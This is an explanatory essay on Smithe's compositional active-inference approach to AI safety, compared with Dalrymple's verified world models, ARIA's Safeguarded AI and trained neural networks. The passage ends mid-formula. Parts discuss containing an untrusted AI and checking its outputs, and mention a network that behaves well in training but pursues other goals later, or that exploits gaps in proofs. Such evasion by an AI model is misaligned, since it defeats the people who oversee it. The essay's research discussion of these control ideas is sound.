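# Toby St Clere Smithe's case for compositional world models as a route to safer AI

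## Who Smithe is and what "compositional" means

Toby St Clere Smithe is a category theorist with a background in computational neuroscience who studies how brains and machines infer the state of the world from what they observe. Smithe argues that engineers should build artificial agents around explicit models of the world, assembled from parts by fixed rules, so that people can check an agent's plans and write its goals as formal conditions. *Structured Active Inference (Extended Abstract)* (St Clere Smithe, 2024) applies this idea to AI safety, but most of the underlying mathematics is older and came from an attempt to describe the brain.

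A world model is a description of how the world behaves, which an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. It is compositional if its parts and the way they connect determine the whole. A wiring diagram is compositional because an engineer who knows what each component does and how the wires connect them can work out what the circuit does.

### From the Bayesian brain to VERSES

Smithe did his doctorate at Oxford on the "Bayesian brain", the hypothesis that brains represent the world with probabilities and revise them roughly as Bayes' rule requires. He started in neuroscience and turned to category theory because he was dissatisfied with the field. In *Compositional Active Inference*, a talk to AI safety researchers and mathematicians, St Clere Smithe (2021) complained that the field had no good account of how its models relate or fit together, and that it kept reinventing concepts.

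In the doctoral thesis *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022), St Clere Smithe credits a 2019 summer school in applied category theory and a grant from the Foundational Questions Institute, which came through the Topos Institute, a mathematics institute in Berkeley that specialises in category theory. In March 2020 Smithe first presented the work to the group of Karl Friston, the neuroscientist whose theory of perception and action it aims to formalise. A paper from May 2020 showed that Bayesian updates compose. The first part of the series "Compositional Active Inference" followed in 2021, and *Compositional Active Inference II* (2022) extended the programme to systems that change over time.

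Smithe later joined the research lab of VERSES, a company with Friston as its chief scientist. In February 2025, Smithe replied to *Category Theorists in AI*, a blog post by the mathematical physicist John Baez (Baez, 2025). The reply said that the work had started during the doctorate, continued on the grant through Topos, and was now funded by VERSES, which had also hired the category theorist Marco Perin. Smithe spent a good deal of time at the University of Strathclyde but considered the work industry rather than academia.

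That arrangement may have ended. On 18 June 2026 VERSES AI (2026) announced that it was discontinuing its AI operations, and it is unclear whether Smithe still worked there or where Smithe works now. The research has continued in some form. ACT 2026's *Accepted papers and talks* (2026), the programme of the main applied category theory conference, includes a paper by Grégoire Sergeant-Perthuis and Smithe on belief propagation, a widely used algorithm for approximate inference. It lists no affiliation for either of them.

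### Generative models, active inference and categories

A generative model is a probabilistic world model that specifies how hidden states change and how they produce observations. Suppose a technician cannot see whether a sealed machine part is faulty, but knows roughly how often such parts fail, how often a faulty one runs hot, and how reliably an alarm detects the heat. This knowledge runs from causes to effects, but when the alarm sounds, the technician needs to reason from the effect back to its cause. Bayesian inversion makes this possible by using a prior, the probability of each cause before the observation, to calculate how probable each cause is after it.

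Active inference, the theory that Friston and others developed, explains both perception and action through an agent's generative model. The agent tries to minimise variational free energy, which measures the mismatch between its model and its observations. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) gives the standard breakdown of free energy into two terms. The first is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the data. The second is the gap between the agent's approximate beliefs and the exact Bayesian answer. The gap is never negative, so free energy is always at least as large as surprisal. An agent can close the gap by revising its beliefs, and it can lower the surprisal by acting so that it observes what its model predicts.

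In this framework, goals take the form of predictions. St Clere Smithe used the example of a system that can sense the surrounding temperature and move about. Its designer gives it a strong prior, which puts nearly all the probability on a comfortable temperature range and serves in place of an explicit goal. Readings outside that range produce high free energy, so the system moves until the readings return to it.

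A category consists of objects and maps between them, with a rule for chaining maps together. The rule combines a map from X to Y and a map from Y to Z into a single map from X to Z. The bracketing of a longer chain makes no difference, and each object has an identity map that changes nothing. Functions between sets form a category. So do probabilistic maps, which take each input to a probability distribution over outputs and are chained by summing over all possible intermediate values. Because the definition requires so little, category theorists find categories nearly everywhere. One restriction in it matters for Smithe, which is that two maps chain only where the output of the first is of the same kind as the input of the second.

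### The 2021 talk

Smithe gave the talk on 12 May 2021 at "Finding the Right Abstractions", an online summit held over three weeks. According to the summit's web page, Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021), category theorists had tools for building abstractions, while many people in AI safety felt they lacked good ones for intelligence and agency. The safety participants came from institutions including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the mathematicians came from Topos and several universities. The organisers also circulated a conversation on AI safety between Jaan Tallinn and David Dalrymple, who later ran a British research programme on mathematical safety guarantees for AI.

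Smithe started from the observation that the world is complicated but "seems to be made of parts plugged together", so anyone who hopes to understand it should use that structure. The slides give examples ranging from neural circuits and Bayesian networks to computer programs and recipes. Because the parts are connected, each behaves as it does only in some surroundings, and a claim about it holds only under some assumptions. Smithe therefore advises asking of any system, "what's the context?"

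This argument is fairly loose. The fact that many things have parts does not establish that the parts that matter for a given problem are few, or that anyone can find them, and Smithe concedes this by saying "seems". The talk does offer a research strategy, which is to assume that the structure exists and see what one can calculate with it.

In the closing slides, which cover open questions, Smithe speculated that an agent's inner model might have the structure of a topos, a kind of category that carries its own logic. He asked whether, if so, one could use that logic to write constraints on how the system behaves. He also asked how one might compare the inner models of two systems to find out whether they agree and, if not, what prevents it. The slides contain no argument about AI risk, and these two questions are the closest they come to one.

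Hirsh, the mathematician who wrote up the summit, thought the two groups had somewhat talked past each other. In *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, Hirsh recalls safety researchers posing a problem, such as how to control a dangerous AI, and category theorists responding by dissecting the concept of control. Hirsh sympathised with the category theorists but in most of these conversations heard no explicit attempt to move from criticism to usable tools. Hirsh proposed a second meeting to test whether any of the abstractions were suited to the task.

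### Inverting a model stage by stage

Smithe's result on Bayesian inversion is a better test of the benefits of composition, because readers can check it with a pocket calculator. Suppose that in the technician's model the part is faulty with probability 0.1. It runs hot with probability 0.8 if faulty and 0.1 if not. The alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if the part is hot and 0.2 if it is not. When the alarm sounds, the technician wants to know the probability that the part is faulty.

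Call the first stage c (from fault to heat), the second stage d (from heat to alarm), and the prior on faults π. In lightly adapted notation, the rule that St Clere Smithe and Perin (2025), in *AutoBayes*, call the Bayesian chain rule is:

(d • c)†[π] = c†[π] • d†[c∗π]

The dagger marks a Bayesian inverse, the dot means "after", and the square brackets hold the prior that each inverse uses. The left side is the inverse of the whole model. The right side inverts the alarm stage first and then the heat stage, the reverse of the order in which the model runs. c∗π is the prior on heat obtained by running the prior on faults through the first stage.

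1. The prior on heat is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17.
2. Inverting the alarm stage with that prior gives P(hot | alarm) = 0.153 / (0.153 + 0.166), or about 0.4796.
3. Inverting the heat stage gives P(fault | hot) = 0.08 / 0.17, about 0.4706, and P(fault | not hot) = 0.02 / 0.83, about 0.0241.
4. Chaining the two gives P(fault | alarm) = 0.4796 × 0.4706 + 0.5204 × 0.0241, or about 0.238.

Direct calculation gives the same result. The alarm goes off with probability 0.76 for a faulty part and 0.27 for a sound one, so the answer is 0.076 / (0.076 + 0.243), or about 0.238.

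The rule works because, in this model, a fault affects the alarm only through heat. Once the technician knows whether the part is hot, the alarm gives no further information about the fault. If a fault could also trip the alarm by a short circuit, the model would need a second connection from fault to alarm, which Smithe and Perin's diagrams can represent. But the chain rule guarantees only that the inverse is right for the model as drawn, so it can't be used to detect a missing connection.

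Modellers also have to choose the priors carefully. Suppose someone inverts the alarm stage on its own and, knowing nothing about faults, assumes that hot and not hot are equally likely. P(hot | alarm) then comes out at 0.82 instead of 0.48, and the final probability of a fault is 0.39. The arithmetic in both stages is correct, but one stage has not passed the other the context it should have, which is the context that modellers should state, according to the talk.

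Someone inspecting a model can check each stage separately. An expert on alarms can judge whether 0.2 is a fair estimate of the false alarm rate without having an opinion on whether 8 in 10 faulty parts really run hot. Some repairs also require recalculating only one stage. If a better alarm cuts the false alarm rate to 0.05, the technician recomputes step 2, keeps step 3, and gets a fault probability of about 0.375. But a change in the fault rate alters the priors for both stages, so both inverses need recalculating.

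Inverting parts separately works less well when they sit side by side. Suppose two machines share a power supply, and a surge tends to damage both. Their faults are correlated, but inverting each machine separately uses only the separate fault rates and ignores the correlation. St Clere Smithe and Perin say that parallel composition of inverses loses information in this way, and in the standard case the loss equals the mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about the other. This matters for safety because components that fail together are a familiar cause of accidents. A modeller can deal with the problem by including the shared supply in the model, but only if they know about it.

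### Approximate inverses and "statistical games"

Exact inversion is easy for one part and one alarm, but it soon becomes impractical as parts are added. Bayes' rule requires a sum over every combination of hidden states, and 30 parts that can each be sound or faulty have more than a billion combinations. For continuous quantities the sum becomes an integral, which often has no workable solution. Practical systems therefore use approximate inverses, which raises the question of how the errors of the parts combine.

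Relative entropy, a common measure of error, is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they diverge. St Clere Smithe and Perin give a chain rule for it: the error of the whole inverse is the error of the second stage plus the error of the first, averaged over what the second stage's approximate inverse passes back. Suppose a method that saves computation puts P(hot | alarm) at 0.6 instead of 0.48 and P(fault | hot) at 0.5 instead of 0.47, and gets the rest right. The alarm stage contributes about 0.029. The heat stage contributes 0.0017 weighted by the 0.6 probability of hot, or about 0.001. The total error in the joint belief about heat and fault is roughly 0.030, so improving the alarm stage would help most.

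Computing relative entropy requires the exact inverse, which was too hard to compute in the first place. Free energy avoids this problem because one can calculate it from the model and the approximate inverse alone. Smithe calls the combination of a model, an approximate inverse and a local measure of loss a "statistical game", by analogy with game theory, where each player has a payoff. St Clere Smithe and Perin write that Smithe's 2023 versions of this definition did not compose well, and they fix this by splitting the loss into two terms. The energy term measures how well the model accounts for the data, and the energies of the stages add together. The entropy term, which favours spread-out beliefs, needs the same averaging as relative entropy. With the two terms kept separate, the free energy of a composite model follows from the free energies of its stages.

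Smithe and Perin compare this to automatic differentiation, which lets software train a large neural network by combining the derivatives of its pieces, and they expect it to help Bayesian methods as much. That is ambitious for a paper without an implementation, and they give some reasons for caution. Passing priors forward takes about as much computation as exact inversion, so it also needs approximations. One also can't always tune the stages separately, because adjusting the first changes the prior that reaches the second, and adjusting the second changes what it sends back. They think software could track these side effects, but they left writing it for future work.

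## Smithe's argument: agents whose plans and goals can be checked

Bayesian inversion gives an agent its beliefs, but the agent's safety depends on how it acts on them. Smithe turns to action in *Structured Active Inference* (2024), which announces work in progress. The short main text makes the argument, and the appendices sketch the mathematics.

Smithe objects to how standard active inference draws the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. It uses a Markov blanket, the set of variables through which the two affect each other. In practice the blanket amounts to a fixed list of observations and a fixed list of actions, and every action is available in every state. Smithe asks how to model someone who gets on a bicycle or starts to drive a car. A cyclist can brake and change gear and a pedestrian can't, but the theory has no standard way to describe an agent whose options change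 like this. The 2024 paper changes the theory, which *Active Inference in String Diagrams* (Tull, Kleiner and Smithe, 2023) had only rewritten in diagrams.

A designer could work around the problem by listing every action and making "brake" do nothing on foot. Textbook Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, already let the available actions depend on the state. Smithe adds a way to connect systems with this feature and to treat a change of boundary as a mathematical object.

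### Interfaces as polynomials

Smithe replaces the Markov blanket with an interface, written as a polynomial:

p = Σ_i y^{p[i]}

Here i ranges over the situations that can arise, and the exponent p[i] is the set of actions available in situation i. The sum means "one of these situations". The variable y stands for a set, rather than a number as in school algebra, which makes p a polynomial functor, a rule that turns sets into other sets.

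The exponents represent what a system receives. A generative model stands in for the world, so it outputs situations and receives actions. In *Polynomial Life* (2022), Smithe had used the same mathematics to describe an organism instead of the world. There, the situations are the shapes the organism can take, and the exponents are what it can sense in each. For instance, a person receives different sense-data with closed eyes than with open eyes.

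A cleaning robot makes a simple illustration (the example is not Smithe's). When docked, it may charge or undock. When roaming, it may move or dock. Its interface is:

p = y^{charge, undock} + y^{move, dock}

Charging leaves the robot docked and moving leaves it roaming, while the other two actions switch between these situations. Both situations happen to offer two actions, so one could relabel each pair "first button" and "second button" and recover a fixed interface. This would not work if the robot had a third action while roaming, such as turning.

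A generative model on this interface has a set of hidden states, which may include details such as the robot's location and battery level. A function assigns a situation to each state, and a probabilistic map takes a state and an allowed action to the next state. Smithe makes the assignment of situations deterministic, because otherwise it is hard to say which actions a state allows. A modeller who wants noisy observations can include the observation in the state.

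### An agent as a model and a controller

A generative model can't run unless something supplies the actions. In Smithe's account, a controller with the dual interface [p, y] supplies them, where y is the trivial interface, with one situation and nothing to choose. Plugging the controller into the model produces a closed system that needs no further input. The agent runs this system forward to predict where its actions will lead.

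For the robot, the dual interface [p, y] describes a controller that receives the current situation and outputs a choice of one allowed action for each situation. The controller has four possible outputs, because it chooses either charge or undock for when the robot is docked, and either move or dock for when it is roaming. No output includes moving while docked, so the interface excludes that mistake whatever the controller has learned.

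An agent, by Smithe's definition, is a generative model on p with a set of states S, paired with a controller on [p, y] whose own states are probability distributions over S. These distributions are the agent's beliefs. The controller has two maps:

- The inference map takes a belief and an observation to a new belief.
- The policy map takes a belief and an observation to an action.

Smithe checks the definition against the classical case, in which the interface never changes, and recovers the usual ingredients of an active inference agent.

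The definition specifies only the types of each map's inputs and outputs. It doesn't require the agent to minimise free energy. A function that ignores its observations would count as an inference map, and so would a trained neural network with the right input and output types. The definition makes it possible to state precisely what one wants to check about an agent, but an agent that satisfies it may still reason badly.

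### What a type check catches

In classical active inference, a policy is any sequence of actions. The robot has four actions, which makes 16 two-step sequences, but only four are possible from the docked state: "charge, charge", "charge, undock", "undock, move" and "undock, dock". Smithe calls the possible sequences typed policies. A computer can reject the other 12 the way a compiler rejects a program that multiplies a number by a name. The share of sequences it can reject grows with the length of the plan. At ten steps, 1,024 of more than a million sequences remain.

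Smithe also gives a more general version, in which any category yields an interface. The category's objects are the situations, and the actions in each situation are the maps that lead out of it. A plan is a sequence of these maps, and it is valid if the category's rule for chaining maps allows it.

This works best when each action has a known result. Smithe's generative models are probabilistic, so the same action can lead to different situations. If the robot's attempts to dock fail one time in ten, the plan "dock, charge" may turn out to be invalid halfway through. The controller avoids this problem by picking an action for each situation as it arises, but then there is no single sequence to check in advance. Smithe mentions in a footnote that weights on the maps could represent chance, but does not develop the idea.

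Software is a natural place to apply typed policies, since an application programming interface (API), the set of requests a program accepts, may allow a payment only after a login. Smithe's own example is a calculator language with addition, multiplication, negation and constants. But as Smithe notes, the machine that evaluates these expressions has a fixed set of inputs, so the example doesn't use the main new feature, though a language with several types of output would.

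A type check doesn't test whether a valid plan is a good idea. Suppose each move carries a 5% chance that the robot falls down the stairs, and a fallen robot still counts as roaming. The plan "undock, move" then passes the type check. A specification, a formal statement of what a system must or must not do, can rule out this plan by capping the chance of a fall at 1%. The cap also has to apply to a defined period, because risk accumulates with each move. If each move carried an independent 0.2% risk, the total risk would be just under 1% after five moves and about 1.2% after six.

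Designers can build some safety rules into the types. For example, they could add a "near the stairs" situation in which the robot may only turn back, and the type check would reject any plan that moves forward from there. This requires the robot to detect when it is near the stairs.

### Goals as logical conditions

Smithe describes typed policies as a step towards formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets its specification. The paper's other claims about safety go further than type checking, and Smithe has developed them less.

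| Claim | In the robot example | How far the paper goes |
|---|---|---|
| A computer can type-check policies | It rejects "charge, move" | Defines the interfaces and sketches the check |
| Logical predicates can express goals and constraints | "The chance of a fall stays below 1%" | Sketches one simple case |
| Designers can gate goals behind certification of safety | The robot may clean the hall only after a proof that its plan meets the cap | Expects this to follow |
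| Managers can pass specifications down | A building manager gives each robot its own cap | Defines managers, but not how they pass specifications |

A predicate is a condition that a thing may or may not meet. Categorical logic, the branch of category theory that Smithe draws on, assigns each system a collection of predicates and gives rules for carrying them along the maps between systems. The paper's example of a predicate is the prior, which adds information to a model about where the system starts. Removing that information gives back the plain model. This example shows that categorical logic applies to generative models, but a prior on starting states can't express a condition such as "never falls down the stairs".

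For conditions like that, Smithe suggests a logic that handles degrees of truth, quantities and time. The paper doesn't develop this logic, but refers readers to a textbook by the logician Bart Jacobs and leaves them to translate its methods to systems.

The logic matters because active inference normally expresses goals as preferences, and one preference can outweigh another. A robot with a strong enough preference for clean floors may accept a 5% risk on the stairs, a trade that a hard cap doesn't allow. Smithe proposes that goals be "gated behind" a certificate of safety within stated bounds, citing Dalrymple for the idea. In the example, the plan "undock, dock" meets the cap without cleaning anything, and the paper doesn't explain what the agent should do if no useful plan passes. It also doesn't explain who would issue the certificate.

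Smithe also wants the logic to account for an agent's surroundings, which builds on the 2021 talk's advice to ask about context. The same robot might stay within its cap in a bungalow but exceed it in a house with stairs. Smithe expects that such cases could be judged from the systems involved and how they interact. But any proof would concern the agent's model of the house, which Smithe distinguishes from the "generative process", the real environment that produces the observations. Smithe accepts that the two may differ considerably.

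### Agents that manage other agents

A manager is an agent whose interface has room for other agents inside it. Suppose a manager has two cleaning robots. It chooses a high-level action, such as cleaning the first floor, and its generative model turns this into an action for each robot. The manager receives the robots' predicted observations, which help it predict what will happen across the whole floor. It also generates observations for the robots to use in their own inference and planning.

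Together the three have a single interface, so a higher-level manager can treat them as one agent. Smithe defines this construction in full and indicates how the layered models that Friston and others call deep active inference arise as a special case. Smithe writes that software could, in principle, assemble such hierarchies automatically.

The main text adds that managers make it possible to pass formal specifications of high-level goals down to the agents that carry them out. The definition doesn't yet provide for this, because it only lets actions, observations and predictions pass between levels. Passing down a specification would also require a rule for dividing it up. If the building has a 1% cap on falls, giving each robot a 1% cap could let the total risk exceed that limit, while 0.5% each would keep it within the limit. A worked-out logic of systems might supply such rules.

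### Agents that change their own structure

Smithe's "meta-agents" apply active inference to their own design. Each situation in a meta-agent's interface is an agent structure, which consists of an interface and a generative model. The meta-agent's actions change one structure into another, so its policy is a sequence of redesigns. Smithe suggests that it might look for the structure that best explains its observations by minimising free energy.

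This raises the safety question of whether a check made before a redesign still holds after it. Smithe does not discuss this question, but his definition partly answers it. After a permitted change, the new model's predictions must match the old model's once states and actions are translated between them. That preserves average risks but not necessarily the risk in each state.

Suppose the robot's model gives a 0.5% chance of a fall per move, which meets the 1% cap. The robot then refines its model by splitting "roaming" into "near the stairs", where it spends a tenth of its time, and "elsewhere". If the risk per move is 5% near the stairs and zero elsewhere, the average is still 0.5%, and the change can satisfy Smithe's condition. But when the robot knows it is near the stairs, its model now gives a 5% risk, so a plan that used to pass should fail. Someone would have to repeat the check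 after the change.

The same condition makes it hard to add new abilities. In any situation carried over from the old structure, each action available after the change must correspond to an old action with the same predicted effect. If a robot gains legs and can climb stairs, climbing has no corresponding old action. Smithe writes that letting agents change their own structure answers the bicycle question, but he doesn't work through the case, and pedalling has no obvious equivalent on foot. It would be easier to include "riding" as a situation in the original interface, though this only helps if the designer thought of bicycles.

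### Is an explicit model easier to understand?

*Structured Active Inference* argues for verification and specification, but not directly for interpretability, which is people's ability to understand why a system behaves as it does. Still, a model with named parts seems easier to inspect than one without them.

Smithe and 19 co-authors make the argument directly in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022), a VERSES white paper. They describe current AI systems as largely "black boxes", which limits how well anyone can explain or audit them. Explicit generative models divide the world into discrete hidden states, so an auditor can query the model and examine its inferences "forensically", including for bias. They also argue that an agent with explicit probabilities can report how confident it is, and that representations which separate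 the causes of the data are easier for people to interpret.

This is plausible for a model like the technician's, where someone chose each number and knows what it means. It is less clear for a large model that learned its states from data. An auditor could get the exact probability of state 4,012 without knowing what that state represents. The white paper doesn't test whether people understand such models better. It does say that biased data will produce biased systems whatever technology people use.

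*Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* (2023), which Smithe co-wrote, uses polynomial interfaces to describe how agents come to share goals, drawing on the philosopher Edmund Husserl's account of how people anticipate what is about to happen. It contains no argument about interpretability or AI safety, but it returns to the question, from the end of the 2021 talk, of how to compare the inner models of two systems. It proposes using sheaves, mathematical tools for joining local pieces of information that agree where they overlap. The agents share a world if their models join up. Otherwise, one can look for the obstruction, which marks a disagreement between them. The paper leaves a demonstration to future work. If the method worked, it might help people find where a machine's model differs from their own, provided they could write both models in this form.

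### The missing exposition and the missing example

Smithe promised that a full expository paper would follow soon, but none seems to have appeared by December 2026. In a comment on Baez's post in February 2025, Smithe was still citing the extended abstract for "a fairly neat story about what an 'agent' is". Later work by St Clere Smithe and Perin allows for models in which the value of one part determines what kind of value another can take. This resembles an interface that depends on the situation, but the work covers inference and leaves out policies and specifications.

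Other researchers have taken up the logic. Baez's list of projects funded by Dalrymple's programme includes one by the category theorist Matteo Capucci on logics for specifying how systems behave over time. Another, led by David Jaz Myers, aims to add formal verification to Myers's systems theory, which Smithe builds on. These projects could supply some of what Smithe's paper lacks, but their future is uncertain. In November 2025, Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* reported that Dalrymple had recently changed the plan, under which Myers was supposed to integrate the teams' formalisms.

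A reader who signs as Andrius made a more basic complaint in online notes on Smithe's *Structured Active Inference*, writing that no particular example drives the paper and that reading it felt like "a shopping excursion, loading up the cart with items for a new home" that the shopper has never seen. Andrius liked the way a polynomial lists several contexts together, but admitted to not following all the mathematics.

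The complaint is largely fair. The paper uses the bicycle as motivation but gives no worked model of it, and the calculator doesn't need a changing interface. In Smithe's defence, an extended abstract has little room for examples, and recovering classical active inference as a special case is a real test of the definitions. The idea of typing what agents exchange has also attracted interest beyond active inference. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself*, describes a separate calculus that connects agents through typed channels, in a post that also discusses large language models. Small examples are easy to build, as the robot shows, but a two-situation robot is simple enough for an engineer to check by hand. A more convincing example would be a system too complicated for that, in which Smithe's methods caught a dangerous plan that ordinary testing had missed.

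## Two other routes: Dalrymple's verified world model and trained neural networks

Smithe took the idea of a safety certificate from David Dalrymple, whose plan for powerful AI also depends on an explicit world model. In Dalrymple's plan, however, the model is separate from the agent, and people use it to test an AI system that they don't trust and may not understand. Most AI developers instead train a large neural network first and then try to make it safe.

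### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple, writing as davidad, published an early draft of the plan in December 2022 as *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The design separates jobs that a large trained network usually does together. One part of the system models the world and finds out what people want, another uses the model to plan, and another acts in real time. Dalrymple's precedent is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves.

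The process runs roughly as follows:

1. AI services draft a world model from scientific data, and people review it much as programmers review each other's code.
2. Other AI services help people state, in the model's own language, which outcomes they want and which they can't accept.
3. A learning algorithm searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that does well in the model. A simulator looks for ways in which the policy could go wrong.
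4. A model checker, a program that works through the behaviour a model allows, proves bounds on how the policy will perform.
5. A bargaining procedure chooses among the policies, and the people affected decide whether to deploy the result.

Dalrymple doesn't expect modellers to know exact probabilities, so the model may contain ranges, and a policy must meet its specification across the whole range. Suppose we know only that each of the cleaning robot's moves has a 0.1% to 0.3% risk of causing a fall. A five-move plan has a total risk of up to 1.5%, which exceeds the 1% cap. A three-move plan passes because its risk stays below 0.9% even in the worst case. Smithe's generative models use single probabilities, so an agent that put the risk at 0.1% per move would accept both plans.

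The plan rests on several hypotheses. The first is that scientists can build a model that is accurate enough and that people understand as well as they understand existing science. The second is that some conditions, stated in terms of the model, make a global catastrophe unlikely if the policy meets them. The third is that checking policies against these conditions will become feasible soon enough to matter. Dalrymple found these hypotheses plausible and argued that if one failed, people would notice before deployment, making the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That seems optimistic about the first hypothesis, because a model can omit something without anyone noticing.

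The plan's main attraction is that nobody has to explain why a network might misbehave. Safety researchers worry that a network could behave well in training but pursue a different goal later, and they have several theories of how this might happen. Dalrymple replied that model checking could rule out any bad behaviour the specification covers, whatever its cause.

A commenter under the post pointed out that any system able to find such a policy would also tend to exploit weaknesses in the proof's assumptions. The commenter thought that if the method worked, a small example should show it, and reported that Dalrymple agreed and planned to produce one.

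### A common language for models

A model of a power grid has to cover the weather, the physics of transmission lines, on/off switches, and uncertain demand. Engineers describe these with different kinds of mathematics. In *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling*, Dalrymple and Lynch (2023) propose using category theory to connect these descriptions so that the combined model has a precise meaning.

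Dalrymple and Lynch accept that a computer often couldn't solve the full model, but it would still give people a standard for judging faster approximations. They contrast it with a model that exists only as 100,000 lines of "mathematically ill-specified Python code", which gives people little reason to trust its answers on untried inputs. The essay is a research agenda built largely on conjectures, and they think it could occupy a large community for decades. They call category theory the only tradition mature and broad enough for the task, but don't compare it with rivals.

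*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Dalrymple wrote with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, describes a wider family of approaches, each with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model.

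### How Safeguarded AI changed course

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out the thesis for a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to the 2022 post saying that the thesis had largely superseded the post, though he still considered the programme an open agency architecture.

The programme was meant for a period in which AI systems are too dangerous to release but can still be contained. Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, quotes Dalrymple's plan to use such a contained system to develop special-purpose agents, each with a safety guarantee for a particular context. Baez compares this to keeping a genie in a box. People give the genie a precise problem, and the box lets the answer out only after checking it. Dalrymple was designing the system for containing the AI and checking its answers, and left open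 how the AI itself would work.

In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to train specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the leading models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the programme needed would probably arrive without its funding, and he had come to think that the programme would more likely than not select no team. His leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

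Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, has taken over as director. In the second version of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million meant for training AI into mathematical tools. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and so turns the programme towards making society more resilient. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where eight projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure, according to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA says that its conviction in the original vision hasn't changed, but that events have refuted one of its assumptions, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Containing AI is less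 useful if high-risk systems are already openly available.

The programme is still betting on category theory for its theoretical basis, and Ammann wants the tools to cover more kinds of system than before. But fewer teams are working on the theory. ARIA lists 22 projects, seven of which are closed, and gives no reasons for the closures. The projects of David Jaz Myers and Matteo Capucci, which come closest to supplying the logic that Smithe needs, are still active.

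### How Dalrymple's plan differs from Smithe's

Smithe puts the world model inside the agent, where the controller uses it to infer and plan. Two robots built this way could have different models of the same house, each with a valid proof about its own model. Dalrymple wants a shared model outside the agent, so that both robots would have to meet the same standard and outsiders could inspect the model. But a mistake in the shared model would affect every system checked against it.

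Smithe and Dalrymple also differ on who writes the model. Smithe's paper doesn't assign the job to anyone, and its meta-agents may revise their own models to fit what they observe. Dalrymple gives people the final say. ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) describes teams of stakeholders, subject experts and AI assistants writing models and specifications together.

Smithe's type check establishes that each action in a plan is allowed, and the paper only sketches how one might prove more. Dalrymple wants a numerical bound on the probability of harm. Ammann puts particular hope in certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. Suppose the robot has a single job to do. It has a 10% chance of passing near the stairs, where it falls 5% of the time, and otherwise it finishes safely. A certificate could give each state a score:

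| State | Score | Average score after the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.008 | 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006 |
| Near the stairs | 0.06 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |
| Finished | 0 | 0 |
| Fallen | 1 | 1 |

The checker confirms that the average score never rises from one step to the next. Since a fall scores 1, the chance of a fall can't exceed the starting score of 0.8%, which meets the 1% cap. The true risk is 0.5%, so the certificate overstates the danger but is still valid. The scores could come from any source, even an untrusted AI, because a small trusted program could check them.

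Both designs can accommodate an opaque network, though Smithe's hopes for safety depend on agents whose structure people can reason about. Dalrymple assumes that the system under test may be opaque. Participants at the 2024 meeting discussed using the verifier to train networks by rewarding them for results that are easier to verify.

St Clere Smithe and Dalrymple have a few documented links. In the acknowledgements to the doctoral thesis, Smithe names Dalrymple as an occasional participant in discussions at the 2019 summer school about autopoiesis, the way living things produce and maintain themselves. Myers, David Spivak and Sophie Libkind also took part, and all three later joined a theory project funded by ARIA. Smithe cites both Dalrymple's programme thesis and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* for the idea of safety certificates. Dalrymple and Lynch also use Myers's systems theory, on which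 Smithe builds, as a test for their own framework. These links are evidence of shared ideas rather than shared funding, since Smithe thanks VERSES for financial support in the paper and isn't among the project leads on ARIA's list.

### The case for trained networks

ARIA's change of course is evidence for the neural-network-centred approach. Its supporters train a large network on a lot of data, train it further to follow instructions and avoid harm, and then test it and study its internals. They can point out that these are the systems that work. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself. Estimates of how long human engineers would need ranged from 2 to 17 weeks. Smithe's 2024 paper has no implementation to compare with this.

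Networks can also make predictions where people have no good model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point to existing AI systems that do so. This is a problem for both Dalrymple and Smithe, because people can't review a model that nobody knows how to write. Richens and colleagues think it reasonable to expect trained agents' abilities to grow faster than people's ability to model the environments they act in.

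The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an intelligent agent needs no internal model because the world is its own best model. Later experiments suggest that networks may build one anyway. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. They never showed it a board, but they could read the pieces' positions from the network's internal values. When they altered those values, the network's predictions changed as though the pieces had moved. A representation of the current board is less than a full world model, which also predicts the result of each action.

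### What a capable agent must know

Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. The environment in their theorem has a finite number of states, and its probabilities don't change. The agent sees the full state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, which may require up to n steps in order, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, then someone who only sets goals and watches the agent's choices can find an estimate P̂ such that:

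|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

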